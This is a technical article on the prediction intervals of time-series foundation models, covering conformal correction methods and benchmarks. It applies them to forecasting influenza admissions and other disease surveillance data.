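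There is little evidence for a difference between architectures. Chronos-2, a patch-based transformer, also stayed below 0.06 on the vehicle counts. (Michael and colleagues describe it as converting values into words, but that was true of the first Chronos.) The first version of Toto, another transformer, had an error of only 0.07 at 1,800 seconds. TiRex, Chronos-2 and Toto all extend forecasts differently from TimesFM and Moirai. TiRex doesn't feed its forecasts back, Chronos-2 covers 1,024 steps in one pass and Toto samples paths. Based on Adler and colleagues' experiment with blocks, we would expect much the same ranking without considering whether a model is recurrent.

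The most dramatic figures also come from very few forecasts. The vehicle series has 7,478 values. Each test at the longest horizon uses 4,500 of them and starts 1,800 values after the previous test, so there is room for only two forecasts. The coverage figure is calculated over thousands of individual seconds, but if the traffic changed level once, the forecasts for nearly all of those seconds would have been wrong.

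### Where the three studies agree

The two studies reach very different conclusions, although their numbers are close where they can be compared. Adler and colleagues call foundation models well calibrated, while *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration*, the later study, finds miscalibration in all of them. TiRex's error averaged 5.6 points over all six of Adler and colleagues' datasets, including the patents, and its pooled error in the later study was 5.0. Adler and colleagues judged the error against two poor baselines, while the later study compared it with the larger errors that appear when horizons are separated. The later study had no baselines, so it cannot show whether a statistical model would have done better.

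All three studies found that calibration gets worse at long horizons, mostly because the intervals are too narrow. The results of the two that tested Sundial also agree, since Michael and colleagues' error of about 0.45 on Polish electricity implies coverage of about 35%. The three studies' results differ more for TimesFM, partly because Adler and colleagues tested version 2.0 and the other two tested the smaller version 2.5.

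For forecasts a few steps ahead, then, a current quantile model's intervals are probably roughly right on average. But an average can hide substantial errors, as the traffic speeds showed, and errors can cancel across more than just horizons.

### Cancellation across series, and changes of regime

Overall coverage can match the stated level even when the intervals are too wide in some regions and too narrow in others. For example, if 80% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in half of the regions and 65% in the other half, coverage over all regions is exactly 80%. The energy benchmark by Obermeier and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Zero-shot Chronos-2 with covariates had a median coverage of about 83% over all data, close to the stated 80%, but the median was about 93% for electricity loads and about 73% for heat.

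Coverage errors can also cancel over time within one series. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) forecast daily bike rentals in Washington with Chronos, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM-2.5. For forecasts up to four days ahead, the models' 80% intervals contained 78% to 80% of outcomes over the whole period, but coverage dropped below 60% in some stretches of 100 consecutive forecasts. Forecast errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks, and the intervals did not widen enough to match.

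Coverage of 60% is too low to be explained by chance. With 100 independent forecasts, coverage should vary by about 4 points around 80%, so 60% is five standard errors away. Cho and Matteson measured a typical deviation of 7 to 8 points, about twice what chance would produce. For the flow of the Colorado River, the deviation was 9 to 12 points at the same horizons.

An influenza season has the same structure. Suppose the department's 80% interval contains the outcome in 36 of 40 quiet weeks and in 6 of the 12 weeks around the peak. Overall coverage is 42 out of 52, or 81%, which looks fine, but the interval misses half the time in the only weeks when beds are scarce. The department should therefore define the peak weeks before looking at the results, for instance as all weeks when the latest count exceeded some threshold, and report their coverage separately. Twelve weeks are enough to reveal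 a failure this large. If the weeks were independent, a correct 80% interval would miss six or more of them only about 2% of the time.

### After fine-tuning

All three calibration studies used only zero-shot forecasts. Fine-tuning is likely to change the intervals, because the quantile loss rewards intervals that match the errors on the tuning data. An overfitted model makes small errors on that data, so it learns intervals that are too narrow for new weeks.

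Obermeier and colleagues compared Chronos-2 before and after LoRA fine-tuning. Coverage fell from 94% to 27% on German electricity load, from 94% to 45% on French load and from 89% to 24% on Californian load. These drops could not be detected from the training and validation losses, which kept falling. Coverage rose on some harder series, for example from 73% to 84% for heat demand in Flensburg. Median coverage over all the data was about 82% after tuning, closer to the 80% target than before, so the median did not reveal the drops either.

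Fine-tuning may not have caused that collapse, although a user would have ended up with the same useless intervals whatever the cause. In a check on nine of the datasets, Obermeier and colleagues cut the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$, and the tuned model's error on French load was still 142% above the zero-shot error, compared with 141% before. Under Adam's update rule, 1,000 steps at the lower rate can move each trained number by only about 0.00001, which leaves the model practically unchanged. The tuned model more likely differed from the zero-shot one in something else, such as how the software prepared its inputs.

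Fine-tuning can also make the stated uncertainty more accurate. *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (2024) used TimesFM to forecast low quantiles of financial returns, which banks use to estimate potential losses, and compared the number of losses beyond the quantile with the expected number. In one comparison, the version fine-tuned for one-step forecasts came closest to the expected number for 22 assets, while the corresponding pretrained version came closest for only one.

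Catastrophic forgetting can also make the intervals wrong. In *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026), full fine-tuning raised Chronos-2's median MASE on 200 unrelated hourly series from 0.69 to 0.89. Coverage was not measured on those series, but intervals that were right for the old errors are unlikely to be right for errors that much larger. A department that tunes a model on influenza and then uses it for another disease needs to check both accuracy and coverage on that disease.

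The department has to check the complete set-up on dates not used for tuning, and should repeat the check whenever it changes the model version, the context length or the covariates. In Michael and colleagues' test, Chronos-2's calibration error on Polish electricity data fell from 0.17 with 120 past values to 0.04 with 624. In Obermeier and colleagues' benchmark, adding covariates lowered TimesFM's median coverage from about 82% to 65% but hardly changed Chronos-2's.

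One year of weekly data is too little to confirm that the intervals are exactly right after such a change, but it is enough to catch a failure like the one on German load. If the weeks are independent, the chance that correct 80% intervals miss in seven or more weeks out of ten is less than one in a thousand.

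## Correcting the intervals with past errors

The department's backtest records how far each past forecast missed. *Conformal prediction* methods can use these errors to set the width of the next interval. They work with any model, even one that outputs only a single number, and leave its parameters unchanged.

### Split conformal prediction

Let $\alpha$ be the accepted miss rate, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. In the simplest method, split conformal prediction, the department sorts the absolute errors of its $n$ past forecasts from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

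$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. It then adds this error on both sides of the new forecast. With 52 errors, $k$ is 53 × 0.9 = 47.7, rounded up to 48. If the 48th smallest error is 35 admissions and the model forecasts 100, the 90% interval runs from 65 to 135. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so each number of weeks ahead needs its own sorted list.

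With too few past errors, the rank is higher than the number of errors, and no finite interval has the guarantee. For example, 18 errors give a rank of 19 for a 95% interval. A 90% interval needs at least 9 errors, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99.

The guarantee is that the interval contains the next outcome with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, provided that the past errors and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. To prove it, add the next error to the $n$ old ones. If every order is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ (ignoring ties). The outcome falls inside the interval exactly when that rank is at most $k$, so

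$$P(\text{inside}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

For the department this is 48/53, or 90.6%. The proof does not require a good model or normally distributed errors. A poor model reaches the same coverage with wider intervals.

This probability is an average over all the sets of 52 errors the department might have collected, and any one set may contain unusually small errors. If the errors are independent, the true coverage of an interval set this way has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Current models' own intervals for forecasts a few steps ahead are often about that close to their target coverage. When they are, a correction based on one year of weekly errors could easily make them worse.

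### Keeping the model's own widths

An interval built from absolute errors is as wide in July as in January, and extends as far down as up. *Conformalized quantile regression* keeps the shape of the model's own interval instead. Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, give the formula. If the model's interval for week $i$ ran from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and the outcome was $y_i$, the score is

$$s_i = \max(l_i - y_i,\; y_i - u_i).$$

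For an interval from 80 to 130, an outcome of 150 scores 20 and an outcome of 100 scores −20. The department sorts the scores, takes the one at rank $k$ and moves both ends outwards by that amount. A score of 12 at that rank widens the interval to 68 to 142, while a negative score narrows it. According to the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), the guarantee under exchangeability is the same as before, and the width still varies with the model's own uncertainty.

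Only the upper end of the interval matters for planning beds. The department can use $y_i - u_i$ as the score, where $u_i$ is the model's 90% quantile, and add the score at rank $k$ to the next 90% quantile. By the same proof, admissions will then be at or below the corrected value with probability at least 90%. This also helps correct an upper quantile that is consistently too low.

### What is left of the guarantee when order matters

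Influenza errors are not exchangeable, because most of the year's largest errors come in the same few winter weeks. Part of the problem is that neighbouring errors resemble each other. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) analyses this for stationary series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. For such series, coverage stays close to the target if the model's quantiles are nearly right and the ranked score from the dependent sample is close to its true value. Because of the dependence, 52 weekly errors carry less information than 52 independent ones would, but a longer history compensates unless a new virus strain or a change in admission policy makes the old errors irrelevant.

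One response is to give recent errors more weight. Each error's weight is a fraction $\rho$ of the weight of the error a week later, and the unknown next error has weight 1. The half-width of a 90% interval is the smallest error for which all errors up to that size make up at least 90% of the total weight. Coverage can fall short of the target, but by no more than a weighted average of how much the distribution of the data would change if each past week in turn swapped places with the new one. The department can't calculate this bound in practice because it doesn't know how much the distribution would change. Short series also limit how quickly it can discount old errors. For a 90% interval, $\rho$ must be above 0.9, because otherwise the past weights never reach 90% of the total and the interval is infinite.

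*Adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, changes the miss rate after each outcome. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the rule as

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and $\lambda$ is a step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, so the next interval uses a higher rank and is wider. Adding up the updates over $T$ weeks gives

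$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}.$$

$\alpha_t$ cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. Above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so $\alpha_t$ falls. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, and the long-run miss rate approaches the target with no assumption about the data.

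With weekly data, the long-run guarantee takes years to become useful. For a target miss rate of 10% and a step of 0.05, the formula guarantees only that the miss rate over the first year is within 37 percentage points of the target. Guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 points takes 380 weeks. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual miss rate is usually much closer to the target.

The step size is also hard to choose. At 0.005, a common value, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.0955, and the interval still uses the 48th smallest of the 52 past errors. Twelve misses in a row lower $\alpha_t$ only to 0.046, so the guarantee does not rule out an interval that misses in every week of an outbreak. At 0.05, two misses in a row lower $\alpha_t$ to 0.01. The required rank is then 53, but there are only 52 errors, so the interval becomes infinite. Some later methods run several step sizes at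 once, but Sanchela and Anand point out that these methods' guarantees concern the quantile loss, not coverage within a short window.

*Quantile tracking* adjusts the half-width directly instead of using ranks, increasing it after a miss and decreasing it otherwise. It has a similar long-run guarantee if the errors stay below some fixed limit. The R package *conformalForecast* (2026) provides sequential methods of this kind.

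### How TimeGPT makes its intervals

TimeGPT has conformal prediction built in. Garza and colleagues explain that when a user requests a forecast, the software first makes rolling forecasts on the latest available data, then uses the model's errors on that particular series to set the intervals. Users therefore don't need to run a backtest themselves to get these intervals.

The number of errors can be very small, however. Nixtla's *Prediction Intervals*, a page of the TimeGPT documentation, forecasts a monthly series of airline passengers. For the first month, the intervals extend 5.9 above and below the forecast at the 80% level, 14.1 at 90% and 21.4 at 99%. The half-width grows by 0.82 per percentage point, both from 80% to 90% and from 90% to 99%, and it also grows linearly in each of the next four months. Under a normal distribution, the second increase would be more than twice the first.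 Interpolating between the two largest of a handful of errors would produce this linear growth. With the usual interpolation formula, there can be at most six errors. By the rank rule, six errors support an interval of at most 6/7, or 86%, so they are too few for a 99% interval.

A short series makes this worse, and may rule out intervals altogether. According to Nixtla's *Data requirements*, TimeGPT can make a point forecast from a single value, but it needs at least 64 weekly, 48 monthly or 300 daily values to produce intervals through Microsoft's Azure service. A region with only eight months of data would get a forecast without an interval.

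The latest data may come from a different season than the forecast. In November, for example, the latest errors are mostly from quiet weeks. The example intervals are also symmetric, while intervals for outbreak counts should extend further above the forecast than below it. A user who wants more control can collect errors with TimeGPT's cross-validation function and apply the rank rule to them, but this requires extra forecasts. Azure AI Foundry lists prediction intervals as a feature of the newer TimeGPT-2.1 without naming the method, so users of that model should check coverage themselves.

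### More history for the intervals

Split conformal prediction splits the history into one part for training the model and another for measuring its errors. A zero-shot model needs only a context, with no part set aside for training. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025) tested whether not needing training data leads to better intervals.

One study compared five zero-shot models, including versions of Chronos and TimesFM, with simple baselines, LightGBM (a decision-tree method) and an average of three statistical models. In one test, it used hourly data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, with 20 test periods and either 93 or 365 days of history. The target was 90% coverage over the next 24 hours. Of the 2,232 hours in 93 days, the zero-shot models used 512 as context, which left 1,720 for measuring errors. LightGBM trained on 80% of the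 data, which left about 400.

| Model | Error, 93 days | Coverage | Width | Error, 365 days | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.36 | 91.3% | 3,953 | 0.43 | 86.3% | 4,113 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 0.42 | 89.4% | 4,108 | 0.49 | 85.8% | 4,296 |
| LightGBM, 80% for training | 0.66 | 89.0% | 5,655 | 0.57 | 89.0% | 5,621 |
| LightGBM, 20% for training | 1.20 | 89.2% | 9,328 | 0.59 | 96.7% | 10,748 |
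| Statistical average | 1.02 | 87.9% | 6,119 | – | – | – |

*Errors are relative to repeating the last value; lower is better. Achour and colleagues did not run the statistical average on 365 days.*

With 93 days of history, Chronos-Bolt's intervals were 30% narrower than those of the better LightGBM version, and their coverage was slightly higher. LightGBM's data had to be split between training and measuring errors, and reserving 80% for measuring errors nearly doubled its forecast error. A zero-shot model avoids this trade-off because it doesn't need to be trained on the data.

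Most of the foundation models' advantage probably came from their accuracy, since smaller errors give narrower intervals. To isolate the benefit of having more errors to rank, Achour and colleagues would have had to limit Chronos-Bolt to 400 errors as well. That benefit should be small with samples this large. If the errors were independent, going from 400 to 1,720 would reduce the standard deviation of the true coverage from 1.5 percentage points to 0.7.

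With a year of history, the foundation models' coverage fell to about 86%, which Achour and colleagues attribute to a lack of exchangeability. The test dates must also have differed between the two set-ups, because Chronos-Bolt's relative error changed even though it had the same 512 hours of context in both. But LightGBM, which took its errors from the latest fifth of the year, stayed at 89%, so errors from other seasons may well have contributed to the foundation models' drop.

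Their weekly data are closer to the department's case, with 100 series of 105 weeks each. The zero-shot models had 37 past errors per series to correct their intervals, and the statistical average had 20. For forecasts up to four weeks ahead, the first TimesFM was only slightly more accurate than the statistical average (0.83 against 0.85), but its intervals were 23% narrower, and both covered more than 96% of outcomes. Having more errors may explain the narrower intervals. But the statistical models also seem to have forecast all 20 weeks from a single date, so their intervals for four weeks ahead included errors from up to 20 weeks ahead, which could have made them wider.

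In a rolling backtest, the department refits ARIMA at each date, so it gets as many errors from ARIMA as from the foundation model over the same year. The foundation model can still start earlier. With three years of weekly data and a context of 52 weeks, it can forecast every week from the 53rd on, which gives 104 errors from two winters. An ARIMA model with a yearly season needs about two years of data before its first forecast, which leaves 52 errors from one winter.

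### Conformal methods on newer models

Achour and colleagues used only point forecasts and the plain split method. Cho and Matteson tested adaptive methods on Chronos, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM-2.5, using four daily or hourly series and a target of 80%. They also measured *local deviation*, which is how far coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts typically was from 80%. Some of their results for one to four steps ahead:

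| Intervals | Bike rentals, Chronos | Colorado River, Moirai 2.0 | Electricity, TimesFM-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 79.6% (7.9) | 73.9% (12.0) | 72.1% (10.3) |
| ACI | 80.3% (10.0) | 79.8% (20.1) | 78.9% (16.1) |
| Quantile tracking | 78.2% (9.6) | 80.0% (19.0) | 79.1% (12.6) |
| Volatility correction | 82.3% (5.1) | 81.0% (6.0) | 79.1% (4.8) |

*Average coverage, with local deviation in percentage points in brackets; for the deviation, lower is better.*

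ACI corrected average coverage, as guaranteed, but made local coverage less stable than it was with the model's own intervals in all 36 combinations of series, model and horizon. A likely reason is that the tested versions set widths from absolute errors, and so discarded the model's information about when its forecasts were less certain. In the table's examples, ACI raised the median width by 63% on the river data and 50% on the electricity data, but reduced it by about 1% on bike rentals.

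The last row is Cho and Matteson's own method. It divides each error by the spread the model had stated, giving a standardized error $e_t$, and forecasts the scale $s_t$ of the next one with a formula from finance called GARCH:

$$s_t^2 = \omega + a\,e_{t-1}^2 + b\,s_{t-1}^2.$$

The numbers $\omega$, $a$ and $b$ are estimated from past errors. Because the formula includes the squared error, a large miss widens the next interval more than a small one. Quantile tracking doesn't use the size of a miss. In this test, each miss raised the interval's half-width by 4% of the average past error, however far outside the interval the outcome fell.

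On the electricity data, the volatility correction matched the coverage of quantile tracking, and its intervals were only 19% wider than the model's own. It has no coverage guarantee that holds regardless of the data, because it depends on the formula describing the errors well. Its advantage also shrinks at longer horizons, especially for 95% intervals.

Sanchela and Anand address the same weakness by changing the ACI rule so that recent local coverage affects the size of each update. This improved local coverage on nine energy datasets.

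### When an outbreak starts

Suppose the department's errors are at most 10 admissions in the year's 40 quiet weeks and larger than 10 in its 12 peak weeks. The 48th smallest of the 52 errors is then the 8th smallest of the peak errors. If the next year is like this one, the interval will contain the outcome in all 40 quiet weeks but in only 8 of the 12 peak weeks. Coverage will be 92% over the whole year but 67% in the peak weeks, when beds are scarce.

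Using only recent errors makes the intervals worse at the start of the outbreak. Suppose the department keeps the latest 26 errors, which in early November all come from quiet weeks. The 90% interval uses the 25th smallest error, which is the second largest, so its half-width is at most 10. When the outbreak begins, the model's errors rise to 30 or more, but the half-width stays at 10 or less until the list contains two such errors. The one-week-ahead interval therefore misses in the first two weeks. The four-week-ahead interval misses in the first five, because by the time the department knows the second error, it has already issued its forecasts up to the fifth week.

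Dividing each error by the model's interval width before sorting helps if the model widens its intervals as admissions rise. The department could also keep a separate list of errors for weeks when the latest count exceeds some threshold. With only 12 peak errors, a 90% interval uses the 12th smallest, so the largest error of the last winter would set the width. Pooling scaled errors from all fifty regions gives a longer list, but the errors still come from the same winter.

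### Four weeks at once

All of these guarantees apply to one week at a time. Suppose each of the four weekly intervals has exactly 90% coverage. In the worst case, no two ever miss together, so at least one misses 4 × 10% = 40% of the time and all four contain the observed values only 60% of the time. That figure rises to 66% if misses are independent and 90% if they always coincide. Influenza forecasts tend to miss for several weeks in a row, so the true figure is probably between 66% and 90%.

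The department can get 90% coverage for the whole four-week path by using a 97.5% interval for each week, since the chance of missing at least one week is then at most four times 2.5%, or 10%. This requires at least 39 past errors at each horizon. The department has 49 from its complete four-week forecasts, which is enough, but the 97.5% interval then uses the 49th smallest error, so the largest error at each horizon determines the width.

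Giving each four-week forecast a single score is less wasteful. The department divides each week's error by the typical error at that horizon, measured on earlier data, and uses the largest of the four ratios as the score. It then takes the 45th smallest of the 49 scores and multiplies it by the typical errors to get the half-widths of the intervals. If that score is 2.5 and the typical errors are 10, 16, 24 and 34 admissions, the half-widths are 25, 40, 60 and 85. Under exchangeability, all four outcomes fall inside their intervals at least 90% of the time. Consecutive forecasts share three of their four weeks, so the guarantee is again only approximate. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* lists JANET, a more developed method for whole paths, but notes that nobody had evaluated it on foundation models.

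A department that orders supplies once a month needs neither approach. It can add up the four weekly forecasts, compare past forecast totals with the actual totals and apply the rank rule to those errors.

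## Forecasting disease surveillance data with a general model

The earlier examples treated the department's weekly counts as final, but real surveillance counts change after publication. Their meaning also changes when hospitals test more patients or an agency changes its case definition. A foundation model receives only the numbers, so the department has to deal with these problems before forecasting.

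### Counts that are still incomplete

Suppose hospital admissions over the last three weeks were 100, 110 and 121, growing 10% a week. Hospitals report late, so the file so far contains all patients from the first week, 95% from the second and 80% from the third, which gives counts of 100, 105 and 97. A model that continues this pattern will forecast a decline in the middle of an outbreak. Epidemiologists call the later correction of these counts a *data revision*, or backfill.

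*Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems* (Hu, Han and Liu, 2026) tests how well models predict surges in CDC's weekly influenza admissions using only the counts as first published. It defines a surge as a rise of at least 20% within two weeks. ContiFormer, the strongest neural network among the paper's baselines, predicted only 48% of the surges. Hu and colleagues think it treated missing reports as a real decline. That is plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the test on final counts, because surges are hard to predict even with complete data.

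A department that has saved every week's file can estimate how complete its latest count is. For each past week, it divides the count first published by the final count, after reports stopped arriving. If the average share is 0.8, it divides the latest count of 97 by 0.8 and gets 121. But if the share has varied between 0.7 and 0.9, the final count could be from 108 to 139, which is consistent with either no growth or very fast growth. The forecast should reflect this uncertainty. One way is to run the model many times, each time correcting the count with the share from a different past week, and then combine the forecast distributions.

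Leaving out the latest week is simpler, but every forecast then has to reach one week further. In the invented backtest table used earlier, this would raise the foundation model's error for the coming week from 10 to 16 admissions. The department can choose between the two methods by backtesting both on its saved files and scoring them against the final counts. If it has no saved files, it can imitate the delay by multiplying the last few counts in each context by plausible shares, and it should start saving the files now. The past errors used to correct the intervals need the same care, because an error measured against a provisional count will change when the count is revised.

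Some series are hardly revised after they are first published. Sentinelles, a French surveillance network, first estimated 44 cases of acute diarrhoea per 100,000 people for the last week of 2025, with a confidence interval of 39 to 48. A week later, the consolidated estimate was still 44, with an interval of 40 to 48 (Sentinelles, 2026). Rates may be less sensitive to delay than counts, because when a practice reports late, the first estimate leaves out both its patients and its share of the population covered. This example covers only one week of one disease, so the department still has to measure revisions in its own data.

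### Zeros, new definitions and the pandemic years

A zero in a surveillance file can mean that nobody fell ill, that nobody sent a report or that the office was closed. The department should mark missing reports as missing, since current models can handle missing values. Summing daily counts into weekly totals removes the weekend zeros. Filling a gap with the last reported value is common but risky, because it adds an artificial flat stretch to the series, possibly at the peak.

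A long run of zeros can also come from a change in reporting. Singapore's public data on hand, foot and mouth disease contain almost no cases between January 2019 and December 2022. The pandemic could explain the later years but not 2019, so the reporting probably changed. A model with these four years in its context would learn that the disease can disappear suddenly.

If an agency counts cases under both the old and the new definition for a while, the department can link the two series. If the new definition gives 30% more cases over ten weeks of overlap, multiplying the older counts by 1.3 makes them roughly comparable, provided the ratio is similar in other seasons. Without an overlap, the department can start the context at the change, or add a covariate that is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The context contains only one such switch, so a zero-shot model may not infer the covariate's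 effect.

The pandemic disrupted nearly every infectious disease series. *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting* reports that chickenpox in Nanjing kept its usual seasonal timing in 2020 and 2021 but at a much lower level. The study added a pandemic indicator to its models to account for the drop, and tested them on periods during and outside the pandemic. Influenza is harder to model with such an indicator. *A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting*, a study of Anhui Province, warns that pandemic measures changed how influenza spread and may also have affected the surveillance itself.

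A department whose counts begin in late 2023 does not have the pandemic break in its data. A department that adds older years to get more winters should backtest the forecast in three ways: with the pandemic weeks included, with those weeks marked as missing, and with the context starting after them.

### Forty datasets and fifteen models

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test on disease data. It covers 40 public datasets, of which 21 are on COVID-19, 9 on dengue, and the rest on influenza, Zika, chikungunya, tuberculosis, measles and chickenpox. Each dataset contains 4 to 107 related series, with 60 to 2,088 observations per series. Fifteen models forecast 7 to 30 days ahead on daily data, 4 to 12 weeks on weekly data and 6 to 24 months on monthly data.

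The two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, ranked ahead of the other models. At the shortest horizons, Chronos-2 had an average rank of 2.04 by MASE and TimesFM had 2.43. The next best was KAN, a neural network that learns its activation functions, with 5.66. TimesFM ranked first at the longest horizons. The differences between the two foundation models were not statistically significant, but most of their leads over the other models were.

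| Dataset | Length | Zeros | Chronos-2 | TimesFM | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Chile | 97 days | 71% | 1.31 | 1.83 | 1.13 (DeepAR) |
| COVID-19, China | 320 days | 75% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.80 (XGBoost) |
| Zika, Mexico | 136 weeks | 75% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 (XGBoost) |
| Tuberculosis, China | 60 months | 0% | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.28 (KAN) |
| Dengue, Brazil | 240 months | 6% | 1.61 | 1.75 | 0.95 (XGBoost) |
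| Chickenpox, Hungary | 522 weeks | 4% | 1.12 | 1.14 | 0.91 (TiDE) |
| Influenza, US (ten series) | 1,200 weeks | 8% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 2.35 (XGBoost) |

*MASE at the shortest horizon; lower is better.*

Panja and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less reliable on short series with many zeros, and that simpler models do better on mosquito-borne diseases, whose outbreaks are more irregular. The MASE results at the shortest horizon don't strongly support either conclusion. Among datasets with fewer than 100 observations, Chile is the only one where another model beat both foundation models. A foundation model was best on 11 of the 13 datasets on mosquito-borne diseases, all except monthly dengue counts in Brazil and the Philippines. A foundation model was also best or tied for best on 18 of the 21 COVID-19 datasets. The department's series has 156 weeks of data, which places it in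 the middle group by length, where the foundation models also did well.

These rankings are weak evidence of how foundation models compare with a well-built alternative. Panja and colleagues trained each competing model for 50 passes through the data with default settings, and acknowledge that tuning could improve them. The models learned to forecast from windows of 24 observations. For weekly data that is less than half a year, so the competing models' input did not include the same week of the previous year. The comparison also omits ARIMA and exponential smoothing, the methods a health department would be most likely to use otherwise.

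Panja and colleagues describe their simplest baseline as repeating the last value, but its errors look wrong for that method. Its typical error on daily cases in Czech regions was 217, compared with 0.9 for random forests. Repeating the last value cannot miss by that much in a week so quiet that other models miss by less than one case. The baseline's errors on several long COVID-19 series are almost the same as those of an untuned transformer, which suggests that both forecast something close to the historical average. Beating this baseline is therefore weak evidence that a model forecasts well.

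The low MASE values on some COVID-19 data can also mislead. Chronos-2 scored 0.008 on the Czech data, which end in May 2024, when there were hardly any cases. MASE divides the forecast error by the average daily change over the whole series, including the huge waves of earlier years. The influenza data end on September 20, 2020. Only one stretch at the end of each series is scored, so even the 12-week test starts in July and contains no influenza season. The results therefore don't show whether either model can forecast a winter peak.

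Panja and colleagues scored only point forecasts, not intervals. They also timed the models on an H100 graphics card, using 11 Belgian COVID-19 series of 1,312 days each. Chronos-2 and TimesFM took less time to set up than the other machine learning models took to train, but longer to produce a forecast. They attribute the slower forecasting to generating forecasts step by step, but Chronos-2 can forecast seven days in one pass, so its size is a more likely reason. N-BEATS and the ordinary transformer were slow to train and did not forecast consistently better.

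### Influenza-like illness in ten US regions

Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, found much less favourable results for zero-shot models. They forecast influenza-like illness, the share of outpatient visits for fever with a cough or sore throat, in the ten regions used by the US health department. Each region has about 1,000 weeks of data, up to early 2025. The models forecast one to four weeks ahead, using the version of each series available on the forecast date.

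| Model | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 0.558 | 1.163 | 1.981 | 0.962 |
| Chronos-T5-base, zero-shot | 0.151 | 0.483 | 0.850 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| PatchTST, trained on influenza-like illness only | 0.129 | 0.355 | 0.548 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on road traffic | 0.131 | 0.345 | 0.527 | 0.684 | 0.422 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on the M4 collection | 0.130 | 0.337 | 0.517 | 0.677 | 0.415 |
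| PatchTST, pretrained on hospital admissions | 0.124 | 0.331 | 0.515 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
| MultiFoundationCore | 0.118 | 0.306 | 0.475 | 0.627 | 0.382 |

*Mean squared error; lower is better. All PatchTST versions finished their training on influenza-like illness.*

The best of the six Chronos versions had a 29% lower average error than ARIMA, but the advantage came entirely from the later weeks. ARIMA beat every version of Chronos one week ahead, so a department that plans only that far ahead would favor ARIMA on these results. ARIMA's average error is high because squaring gives large errors more weight, and week four alone accounts for half of the total.

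PatchTST, trained only on about twenty years of influenza-like illness data from ten regions, had a 36% lower average error than the best Chronos model. Pretraining lowered its error by a further 6% with hospital admissions, 5.5% with M4 (a large mixed collection of time series) and 4% with road traffic. The source of the pretraining data made little difference, so most of the gain came from general properties of time series. Refitting PatchTST every ten weeks without pretraining gave the same average error, 0.422, as pretraining on traffic.

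The small additional benefit of pretraining on hospital admissions may not be real. Those data cover only about the last three winters, which overlap with the test period at the end of the influenza series. If the pretraining included these winters in full, the training data already showed when admissions peaked. Traffic and M4 contain no information about the dates of influenza peaks, so their results are more reliable evidence that pretraining helps. However, the error of another transformer, iTransformer, rose slightly from 0.471 to 0.490 after pretraining on COVID-19 deaths.

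MultiFoundationCore, Jafari and colleagues' own model, combines the outputs of several pretrained models and learns how much weight to give each. Its average error was 13% below that of PatchTST without pretraining. Averaging forecasts often improves accuracy, so a comparison with a plain average of the same models would show how much the learned weights add.

The paper also tests models on regions left out of the training data. PatchTST's one-week error was 31% higher there than in the main test, which Jafari and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of forecasting unfamiliar regions. But the error of zero-shot Chronos-T5-base, which they had not trained on any of the regions, also rose, by 44% from 0.151 to 0.218, so the held-out regions or periods were probably just harder to forecast. This is mildly encouraging for regions that have only recently started collecting data, because a model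 trained on their neighbours may transfer better than the raw errors suggest.

One experiment very similar to the department's task used about three years of weekly influenza admissions. TinyLSTM, a recurrent network with only a few units, was the best model using admissions alone, with an error 27% lower than PatchTST's. Adding influenza-like illness as a covariate reduced TinyLSTM's error by another 10%, and only MultiFoundationCore did better. The comparison did not include Chronos or TimesFM, and three winters provide little data for testing. Still, the department should include a very small trained network in its backtest and try influenza-like illness as a covariate.

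### Why the two rankings disagree

The two studies probably use the same ten regions, since one of Panja and colleagues' influenza datasets contains ten weekly US series. On those series, an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had six times the error of Chronos-2 and twice that of the faulty baseline. In Jafari and colleagues' test, an LSTM beat every version of Chronos, with an average squared error of 0.449 against 0.683 for the best version. Given that result, the LSTM's failure in Panja and colleagues' study is more likely due to default settings and the 24-week window than to an inherent weakness at forecasting influenza.

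The foundation models also differed. Jafari and colleagues tested the original Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, but not Chronos-2 or TimesFM. They also list Chronos-Bolt as forecasting one step at a time and feeding each forecast back in, although it can produce all four weeks at once. Newer models seem to do better on this kind of data. In an October 2026 paper, Ansari and colleagues report that zero-shot Chronos-2 was competitive at short horizons with RespiCast, the ensemble of European epidemic forecasts, and more accurate at longer ones, especially for acute respiratory infections.

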